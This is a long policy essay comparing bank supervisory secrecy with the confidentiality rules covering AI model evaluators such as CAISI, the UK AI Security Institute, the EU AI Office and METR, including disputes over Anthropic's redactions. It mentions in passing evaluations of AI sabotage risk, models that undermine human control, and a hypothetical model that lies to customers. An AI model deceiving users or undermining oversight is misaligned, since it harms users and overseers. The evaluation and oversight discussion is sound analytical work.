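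Robert Brian Thompson, who supervised bank examinations at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, admitted insider trading and lying to his employer about his trades (Department of Justice, *Former Senior Manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond Pleads Guilty*). But insider trading law doesn't fit every leak. An analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago took confidential documents shortly before leaving for a new job, and prosecutors charged him with misdemeanor theft (Department of Justice, *Former Senior Analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago Pleads Guilty*). *Blaszczak* has made that kind of charge less certain.

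The loss of section 641 may matter less for banks and bankers than it seems. Regulators fined Goldman $86.3 million and banned Bansal and Jiampietro from banking for life, using civil powers that don't depend on whether information is property. The loss matters more for outsiders. A hedge fund trader or a technology consultant who receives an examination report may not care about a ban from banking, and the Trade Secrets Act wouldn't usually apply to either.

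## What does supervisory secrecy cost the public?

Secrecy can hide a supervisor's mistakes as well as a bank's. If examiners let a failing bank keep operating, the public may find out only when the bank collapses. The best evidence on whether secrecy changes how supervisors behave comes from a 1989 US law that made bank regulators publish their final enforcement orders. These orders are binding instructions to fix a serious problem, such as too little capital, and regulators usually issue them only after informal pressure has failed.

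### After the orders became public

Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared regulators' behavior before and after the law made enforcement orders public. Afterward, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on information that outsiders could also see. The orders became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate.

*Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, an early draft by Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), describes the method and the size of the effects. It covers 1985 to 1997 and compares 1,105 banks that received a severe order with 920 similar banks that didn't. Orders from before the law were secret, and the FDIC and the National Archives had turned down the researchers' requests for them. But regulators had to announce when they ended an old order, and the announcement gave the bank's name and the order's original date, so the researchers used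 those announcements to identify the secret orders.

After the law, a bank that hadn't yet received an order was five times as likely to get one in any given quarter as a bank in similar condition before the law. That figure is probably too high because the draft undercounts early orders. An order that ran from 1985 to 1988, for example, was never publicly announced. The researchers limited the undercount by starting only four years before the law, since most orders last two to four years.

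The evidence on public information depends less on counting every order. Before the law, a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank at the 25th percentile. Afterwards, it was 1.81 times as likely. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* describes a later draft in which the increase was smaller, from 1.48 to 1.75. That draft also found that orders became 46% longer and took an extra 5.5 years of education to understand.

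The savings-and-loan crisis, in which large numbers of American mortgage lenders failed, is the obvious rival explanation. It prompted the 1989 law, which also gave regulators more resources and allowed bigger fines, so they might have become stricter even if the orders had stayed secret. Kleymenova and Tomy got similar results when they replaced the years just after the law with 1994 to 1998. They also controlled for how closely regulators watched each bank, using measures such as its distance from their field office, but they couldn't completely rule out the effect of the extra resources.

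Comparing counties by their local newspapers is a better test, because the crisis and the new powers were national. After the law, regulators were 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with more newspapers per resident, and they acted 31% faster there, according to Chicago Booth. This suggests that regulators cared how they looked to the public, although counties with many newspapers may differ from others in ways that also affect enforcement.

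It is less clear whether supervision improved. A regulator who expects criticism may prefer to act on figures that outsiders can check, even when a private conversation with the bank's managers would reveal more. Regulators would also rely more on public figures if banks had stopped confiding in them, as the candor argument predicts. The study measures what regulators did, not what banks told them, so its results fit either explanation.

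### What depositors did

When the FDIC proposed publishing enforcement orders in 1985, banks warned that this would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the proposal, and it stalled until Congress acted four years later.

Depositors withdrew money once the orders were public, but not on the scale of a typical run. In the 2019 draft, total deposits at banks under a public order fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to deposits at banks that had received secret orders, a comparison that isolates the effect of publicity. Uninsured deposits, which customers can lose if the bank fails, fell by 24.9% relative to those at similar banks with no order, so that figure also includes the effects of the order itself and of the bank's underlying problems.

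Kleymenova and Tomy, in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that deposits withdrawn after regulators disclosed an order against a bank mostly went to other banks in the same or surrounding counties, and came back in the years after the order ended. Publicity therefore hurt particular banks without driving savings out of the banking system. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, followed individual accounts at one distressed bank and found that uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news, while deposit insurance made customers less likely to leave.

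Banks under public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under secret orders, and they failed almost nine months earlier, according to Chicago Booth. But *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021), an earlier version of the main study, found that banks' capital and loan quality had improved. Closing the failed banks sooner probably saved the deposit insurance fund money if they were beyond saving, but publicity needlessly destroyed any that could have recovered. The averages don't show how many of the failed banks could have recovered.

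### Customers, investors and historians

The 1989 law covered only final orders, so the examinations that lead to them are still secret. In Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, describes how this secrecy hurts bank customers. Examiners may discover that a bank discriminates by race, or that it processes customers' payments in the order that produces the most fees. They often choose not to tell the public, and customers who don't know about the practice can't avoid it.

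Investors lose because a bank isn't allowed to tell them what its supervisor thinks of it, even if that would affect its share price. Other publicly traded companies generally have to disclose bad news of that importance at some point. Tahyar gives the example of companies that own banks, which must be both "well capitalized" and "well managed" to enter certain businesses. The Federal Reserve can restrict a company that fails either condition. A study of 60 such companies found that nearly all told investors they were well capitalized, but many didn't mention whether they were well managed. The Federal Reserve treats a failure on management as confidential, so investors can't tell whether a company that doesn't mention its management has failed that condition.

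While Conti-Brown and Sean Vanatta were writing a history of bank supervision since the Civil War, agency lawyers told them that the law forbade releasing some records more than a hundred years old. Agencies had destroyed other records. Without old files, nobody can check whether supervisors' past judgments were sound.

Conti-Brown proposes three possible reforms. The most extreme is for regulators to abolish confidential supervisory information (CSI) altogether. The second is to publish selected parts of it, such as final ratings and redacted examination reports. The third is to keep every record and publish them all after a delay. The Federal Reserve already does this with its interest-rate deliberations, which it publishes after five years. He would prefer a delay of years but would accept decades.

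### Criticism that a bank may not quote

Tahyar is more concerned about the rule of law. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. A bank supervisor can achieve much the same effect privately by telling each bank what it expects, since a bank that ignores the advice risks a worse rating. Tahyar calls the result "secret lore". Regulators' guidance on lending to heavily indebted companies, for example, began as confidential letters that banks couldn't show their clients. The Federal Reserve also had largely unpublished standards for when an investor has too much influence over a bank, and one of its governors said some could be learned only from an experienced insider.

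A bank that thinks its examiner is wrong has few ways to say so. It can't publish the criticism to rebut it, and it risks breaking the rules if it compares its treatment with other banks'. It can appeal, but only to the agency that made the decision, and part of its rating depends on how readily its managers respond to criticism. The law does, however, let the head of the OCC publish a national bank's examination if the bank's response is unsatisfactory. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar add in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows* that banks haven't been able to use supervisory material to defend themselves against accusations of breaking the rules.

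This argument suits banks, which would like to publish the criticism they can rebut and keep the rest quiet. But people who don't usually side with banks also support it. Steele is a former Treasury official, and Gannon and colleagues say that they normally disagree about policy. They note that some people suspect supervisors of being too close to banks, while others suspect them of using secrecy to pursue political goals. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the confidential files.

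In Senate testimony titled *Guidance, Supervisory Expectations, and the Rule of Law*, Tahyar (2019) proposed narrowing secrecy to the minimum needed to keep banks and the financial system safe, limiting the use of supervision to make policy, and training examiners in administrative law. Tahyar would still keep examinations confidential, because examiners need candid answers and their reports contain private details about borrowers.

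### Runs and frank criticism

Mehran and Spatt, writing in CLS Blue Sky Blog, say the regulators' warning about bank runs is probably a myth. They point to leaks in 2023 and 2024 that caused no runs, including one showing that 11 of 22 large banks had only a middling grade for managing operational risk. This is weak evidence, because a count of banks doesn't tell depositors which ones to leave, and a bank with poor operational controls may still have plenty of money.

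The 1989 law is a better guide because under it regulators named the banks. Its results suggest that bad news from a regulator usually causes a steady loss of deposits, but they come from before customers could move millions by phone. Disclosure is also most dangerous for banks with many uninsured depositors, so a disclosure rule that is safe for a small savings bank may not be safe for every bank.

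The regulators' other argument, that disclosure would make banks and examiners less frank, is harder to test. Mehran and Spatt report from conversations with supervisors that examiners already hold back because they fear being wrong or expect a fight with the bank's managers. They may put off a downgrade for several quarters even when the bank is clearly in poor condition. Publishing ratings might make examiners still more cautious, because a mistaken downgrade would do more damage. It might also embarrass them into acting, which is closer to what happened with enforcement orders after 1989. But those orders were a last resort, and examiners may be less willing to publish an early suspicion.

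### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after customers withdrew about $42 billion in one day. They were reacting to the bank's own announcement that it had lost money on bonds and needed more capital, so the secrecy of its examinations did not prevent the run. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank, along with examination letters and ratings that are normally secret. The public learned that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed.

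The release of the records let outsiders dispute the Federal Reserve's assessment of its own performance. Two analysts at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, used them to reconstruct how the ratings had changed, and reached very different conclusions from the official review. Mehran and Spatt think the timeline shows that examiners were confused and indecisive. Another analysis they cite found that the bank was effectively insolvent by September 2022, almost six months before it failed.

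Publishing the file earlier might not have saved the bank. Mehran and Spatt concede that disclosure probably wouldn't have helped much, because the supervisors' assessments were inadequate. Banks also file public financial reports every quarter, so investors could have spotted the bond losses without seeing any secret letter. The release was more useful for judging the supervisors than an earlier one would have been for warning depositors.

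The disclosure also happened only because the Federal Reserve chose to make it. The agency wrote the review and selected the documents, and nothing obliges it to do the same after the next failure. The OCC's August 2026 proposal states that supervisory information stays confidential whether or not the bank is still operating. The fear of runs is hard to use as a justification once a bank has closed, because depositors can no longer run on it.

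### The Boeing 737 MAX

Outside banking, secrecy can prevent independent experts from checking a safety decision. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the design, grounded the aircraft and then let it fly again in November 2020. Flyers Rights Education Fund, a passengers' group, requested the documents behind that decision under FOIA so that its own experts could review them.

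The FAA withheld much of the technical material under Exemption 4 as Boeing's confidential commercial information. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the agency in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), rejecting the group's argument that officials' public promises of transparency about the aircraft's return had ended Boeing's expectation of privacy.

Boeing had a real interest in secrecy, because a rival could learn from its engineering work. The public also had an unusually good reason to want a second opinion, since the FAA had approved the aircraft before the crashes. European regulators provided a second opinion of sorts by reviewing the changes themselves before letting the plane fly again, and they could see confidential material without publishing it. Private experts can't get that kind of access through FOIA, because an agency can't release a record to one requester on condition that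 nobody else sees it. The court therefore had to choose between making Boeing's documents public and withholding them.

### Outcomes, ratings or old files

Publishing outcomes but not conversations is the remedy with the best evidence behind it, because American bank regulators have done it since 1989. The public can see what a regulator decided, while managers and examiners can still talk in private. But a regulator that never acts has nothing to publish. The Federal Reserve hadn't issued a formal order against Silicon Valley Bank before the bank failed, so depositors would have learned nothing from this remedy. Regulators can also use informal agreements, which they don't have to publish.

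Ratings would fill that gap, because every bank has one. Mehran and Spatt argue that publishing them early could push a weak bank to sell itself while it could still find a buyer. But a rating is only as reliable as the examination behind it, and a year-old rating could reassure depositors who ought to worry. Publishing ratings also risks making troubled banks less open with their examiners, more than publishing final orders does.

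Releasing supervisory information after a delay is the safest remedy for banks but the least useful for their current customers. The OCC has proposed release after 25 years, except where there is good cause to withhold something, such as personal information, which the agency could black out. The agency reasons that most of the people involved will have left by then and most of the criticisms will no longer apply, so disclosure would be very unlikely to discourage frank discussion. It also expects disclosure to help researchers learn how supervision worked and help the public hold the agency to account.

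The first half of that reasoning is convincing, but it undermines the second. An examiner's letter from 2022 would become available in 2047, when the people who wrote it have probably retired and can no longer be held to account in practice. The OCC has asked whether another age limit would be better, and whether it should remove names or combine the data before release. A single limit may be wrong, because the reasons for secrecy expire at different times. The risk of a run ends when the bank closes, but an examiner may worry about a blunt letter for a whole career. EU courts already presume that most business secrets lose their importance after five years.

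Delayed release also works only if the records survive, so Conti-Brown paired it with a ban on destroying old files. Without the ban, an agency could destroy embarrassing records in year 24, just before their release in year 25.

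## What protects the information AI evaluators receive today?

What protects an AI developer's secrets depends on who evaluates its systems. A US official who leaks them can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act. The EU's AI Act has its own confidentiality article. A private evaluator is bound mainly by its contract with the developer, which usually also lets the developer remove material from what the evaluator publishes.

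### Government testers in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. A bank's file contains nothing quite like these models, which a thief could use at once with a stolen login.

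Legal protection for CAISI's files depends partly on the kind of agreement the developers signed. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can enter a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, with a company. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information it obtains from the company. For up to five years, it may also protect results of the joint research that would have counted as confidential if the company had supplied them, including from FOIA requests.

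The second rule would matter a great deal to an AI developer, because much of what CAISI learns comes from its own tests, and courts disagree about whether Exemption 4 covers results that an agency's staff produced. A CRADA would avoid that dispute for five years, probably longer than most of today's models will stay in use.

But the developers don't seem to have signed CRADAs. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, memoranda of understanding. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson used the same term for the updated versions. NIST didn't name the legal form of the three agreements it announced in May. It does use the word CRADA when it has signed one, as in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI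 Evaluations* (2026). OpenMined is a nonprofit whose software lets people run tests while the data or the model stays confidential.

A developer could sign both a memorandum and a CRADA, or a memorandum that itself promises confidentiality, so these labels don't settle the question. Such a promise gives less protection than the statute, because an agency can't create a new FOIA exemption by agreement.

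Suppose xAI gives CAISI an unreleased model and a description of how the company trained it, and CAISI finds that the model can break into a common type of factory control system. If only a memorandum covers the exchange, Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act probably protect the training description, and a promise of confidentiality would give the assurance of privacy that some courts look for. CAISI's finding is harder to protect as business information, because its own staff produced it.

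The government could classify the finding instead, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. FOIA has a separate exemption for classified information, and leaking it can bring a far longer sentence than the one-year maximum under the Trade Secrets Act. But classification exists to protect national security, so it wouldn't cover a result that was merely embarrassing, such as a finding that the model often lies to customers.

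Developers also can't be sure how many officials will see their information. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through a taskforce that CAISI convenes. The Trade Secrets Act binds the federal employees among them, but it doesn't list ordinary contractors.

CAISI has sometimes left developers to describe the results. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, the two companies published posts about the improvements they had made, and NIST referred readers to those posts. Readers have to rely largely on the companies' own accounts to judge how serious the problems were.

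In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't check which agencies may see a model under the framework or what those agencies may do with the results, while a bank can look up the regulation that governs its examiners.

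### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Britain has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. The institute's staff owe a duty of confidence under the common law and the civil service rules, and the Official Secrets Act makes it a crime to leak certain information about defence, security and international relations. An official who gave a journalist a developer's revenue forecast would probably lose their job but might not have committed a crime.

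Two exemptions in the 2000 Act matter most to developers. Section 41 covers information that the institute obtained from someone else, if the supplier could sue over its disclosure. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, but the institute must still release either if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the case for secrecy.

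A developer's description of its training methods fits section 41 well, but the institute's own test results do not, for much the same reason that they fit Exemption 4 badly in the United States. To withhold them, the institute would probably have to rely on section 43 or a national security exemption, both of which require it to weigh the public interest. A requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order the institute to release the results.

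The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and either evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, expressly including trade secrets and source code.

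Article 78 covers outside experts, whom the US Trade Secrets Act leaves out. If the AI Office appointed a private laboratory to test a model, the laboratory would owe secrecy under the AI Act as well as under its contract. However, Article 78 sets no penalty for a leak. An EU official would face the Commission's disciplinary rules, and an outside expert would face whatever penalties national law and the contract provide.

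Article 78 is also meant to limit how much can leak. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. US bank regulators similarly concluded that they should take fewer copies after hackers read the OCC's email. But once a file is deleted, nobody can use it to check whether the AI Office judged a model correctly.

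The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have an arrangement with it that adequately protects confidentiality. If the AI Office found a dangerous ability in an American model, it would need such an arrangement before sending CAISI the confidential details. The EU's general law on public access to documents also covers the AI Office, because it is part of the Commission.

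### What private evaluators sign

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has six staff working inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic let them in, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of Anthropic's computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators read that information instead and tell the public what they conclude.

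Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bank examination is similar, except that a bank can't edit what its examiner writes. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

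OpenAI announced comparable terms for METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

METR has worked under several versions of this arrangement. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was cut from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions, and that company review was reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as a formal oversight document. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company,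 and each company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model was more useful to outsiders. METR read the unredacted report and published an assessment of the redactions with its review, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them (METR 2026). Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they could learn whether a reviewer who had seen them thought they should have been removed.

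How well a contract protects information also depends on the habits of the people who sign it. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating that model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them that they can give away a secret through a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen, or by denying access to one model when they usually decline to comment. It also mentions bets on public prediction markets, where a researcher who has seen an unreleased model could have an unfair advantage.

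These rules can't keep out a determined intruder. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Even the OCC missed intruders for almost two years, so developers have reason to worry about a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several of them.

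If an evaluator leaks a developer's confidential information, the developer can sue for breach of contract. US trade secret law also lets the owner sue someone who discloses a trade secret despite a duty to keep it secret. Stealing trade secrets for somebody's economic benefit is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A METR researcher who sold Anthropic's training methods to a rival could therefore face a longer sentence than the Trade Secrets Act allows for a federal official who leaked them.

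Despite the similar names, trade secret law covers much less than the Trade Secrets Act. It wouldn't usually cover an embarrassing safety result that was of no use to a rival, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with the evaluator. A nonprofit probably couldn't pay damages on the scale of an AI company's losses. Losing access to future models is probably a stronger deterrent for an organisation that depends on that access.

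These contracts offer weak protection when a third party sues the developer. A journalist can't use FOIA to get METR's notes, because METR isn't a federal agency. But someone suing Anthropic or OpenAI could subpoena the notes, and a confidentiality agreement between private parties doesn't override a court's power to demand evidence. The evaluator could ask the judge for a protective order, but the evaluator would have no equivalent of the bank examination privilege. A developer that had shown the evaluator legal advice would also risk losing attorney-client privilege, as Qwest did.

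### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows most clearly how redaction rights work in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

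METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The published evidence included Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

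When METR included models from all developers in the index, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Readers could at least see the disagreement in the data and judge it for themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Under the terms given at the start of the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic told METR that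 it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of which uses of AI save researchers the most time would be valuable to a competitor. It might also speed up the whole industry, which many people concerned about safety want to avoid. But an outsider can't tell whether each redaction was necessary, and some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret.

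The loss was greater because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about what that evidence means, whereas if Anthropic had removed a single clear measurement, they would only have had to trust METR to report it correctly.

Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of reliance about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. The essay argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Investors can rely on a financial auditor without seeing a company's ledgers because accounting has detailed standards. AI evaluators have no such standards, so the evidence behind their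 verdicts matters more.

Despite the redactions, the public learned some things that were awkward for Anthropic. The company's public risk report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

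The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over this review and did not remove the criticism. This is some evidence that it wasn't using those rights to protect its reputation, though outsiders cannot compare the published criticism with whatever Anthropic removed.

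### A committee that wants the full report

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. The company refused a week later. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

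Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking to see it in confidence by December 11. The reply is strong because a rival developer learns nothing from a document that only the committee reads. Anthropic could answer that committees sometimes leak, but it didn't make that argument in its first letter.

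The METR arrangement seems to have no rule for such a request, whereas the Federal Reserve has rules for sharing confidential supervisory information (CSI). METR has read the missing evidence but presumably can't show it to the committee unless Anthropic agrees. If CAISI had done the study, it couldn't have used FOIA's exemptions to refuse a request from the US Congress, because the statute expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress.

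### State laws and federal proposals

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects information that developers give to the public and the state more than information they give to evaluators. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but they may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. METR gives readers a similar notice, but only because its agreement with Anthropic allows it.

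Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. SB 53 exempts these reports and summaries from the state's public records law. Unlike Byrne, SB 53 has a gateway that lets the office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

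From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Keeping developers anonymous may be difficult because there are so few large ones. If the summary described two incidents and one was already in the news, readers who knew the industry might guess which developer had the other.

SB 53 gives evaluators no right to see or publish a developer's information. The developer only has to disclose how far third parties took part in assessing its model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers redact the safety documents they publish and requires them to report incidents to the state. Under either law, METR's secrecy duties would still come from its contract.

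Federal policy is less settled. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six of them have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and the government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Because the commitments are voluntary, the auditors' secrecy will presumably depend on contracts too. A company could sign its contract before it knows what the standards require.

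*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would give the Commerce Department a regulator for advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank examiners have offices inside large banks. If those evaluators were federal employees, the Trade Secrets Act would bind them without a new secrecy clause. A clause would still be needed to bind contractors, to protect the evaluators' own results, or to stop a developer from advertising a favourable assessment.

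### Who is bound, and who decides

| Who receives the information | What binds them | Sanction for a leak | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI staff | Trade Secrets Act, and any terms in the developer's agreement | Up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal; more for classified information | The agency, subject to FOIA and to suits by the developer |
| UK AI Security Institute staff | Duty of confidence and civil service rules; Official Secrets Act for some security information | Discipline or a lawsuit; prosecution for official secrets | The institute, subject to the Freedom of Information Act and the Information Commissioner |
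| EU AI Office staff | Article 78 of the AI Act and the EU treaty's secrecy article | Discipline | The Commission, subject to the EU's access law |
| Experts the AI Office appoints | Article 78 and their contracts | Depends on national law and the contract | The Commission |
| METR at Anthropic | Contract and trade secret law | A lawsuit and loss of access; prosecution for stealing trade secrets | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
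| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Contract and trade secret law | Same as for METR at Anthropic | The assessor, after OpenAI's redactions and any delay it requests |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Probably contract and trade secret law | Probably the same | Depends on the contract |

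## What would an equivalent secrecy regime for AI evaluators need?

Outside the EU, private AI evaluators owe secrecy mainly under contracts with the developers they assess, and the most detailed proposals of 2026 would mostly improve those contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors see developers' secrets under confidentiality duties backed by contracts, professional discipline and, where appropriate, the law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. A legislature could build a statute from these ideas and the older rules on banks and auditors.

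### What differs from banking

Bank examiners keep their findings secret partly to prevent runs, and AI developers have no depositors to start one. Customers may leave after a bad test result, but those who leave last don't lose savings. Investors may sell their shares, which matters to companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) notes. But companies that sell shares to the public generally have to disclose important bad news anyway. An AI evaluator can therefore publish an unfavourable conclusion with less risk than a bank examiner can.

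Some of what AI evaluators see needs much stronger protection than a loan file. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. Test results can be dangerous too. They may include a method for getting past a model's safeguards, which may be very useful to someone planning a cyberattack even if it is worthless to a rival company.

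Trade secret rules let the owner publish the secret. That suits information like Monsanto's pesticide formulas, because publishing them would mainly have hurt Monsanto. But publishing a way to make a model help with a biological weapon would endanger other people, even if the developer agreed to it. Such information needs a separate category, closer to the military secrets that governments classify.

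### A duty that covers private evaluators

The EU's financial directives impose secrecy duties on the outside auditors and experts that supervisors use, and the AI Act does the same for experts the AI Office appoints. A US statute could go further and bind anyone who receives protected information through an AI evaluation, including a nonprofit's subcontractors and former staff. Developers would then have a stronger remedy than suing an organisation that couldn't pay for the damage. The public could also read the statute's rules, whereas Brundage and colleagues say the terms of today's contracts are rarely visible.

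A ban on disclosure works badly for knowledge that people remember. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on what they have learned. For example, an evaluator who has seen one developer abandon a training method may look doubtful when a second developer describes the same one.

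According to Reuters, measures under discussion include having a developer's staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They cite the one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work with a bank they supervised. They add that developers' own employees may be able to move straight to a rival, so an evaluator with a waiting period could be the smaller risk. But few people are qualified for this work, and a long wait would deter some of them.

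Criminal penalties could also make evaluators too cautious. The OCC thinks the reference to such penalties in its own rules had this effect on banks. A small nonprofit with one lawyer might leave anything doubtful out of its reports. The statute could limit this by allowing prosecution only of people who knew the disclosure was illegal, as the Trade Secrets Act does in practice, and by protecting anyone who publishes through the agreed procedure.

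### What counts as secret, and for how long

The *Baumeister* test offers a good starting point, because it protects information only if it isn't public and its disclosure would probably do harm. An AI statute could list the harms that count:

- giving a competitor a valuable method
- helping someone steal a model, misuse it or attack a computer system
- spoiling a test, for example by revealing its questions

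The list of harms that justify secrecy wouldn't include embarrassment to the developer. A finding that a chatbot often lies to customers might reduce the developer's sales, but it would stay secret only if publishing it also caused one of the listed harms.

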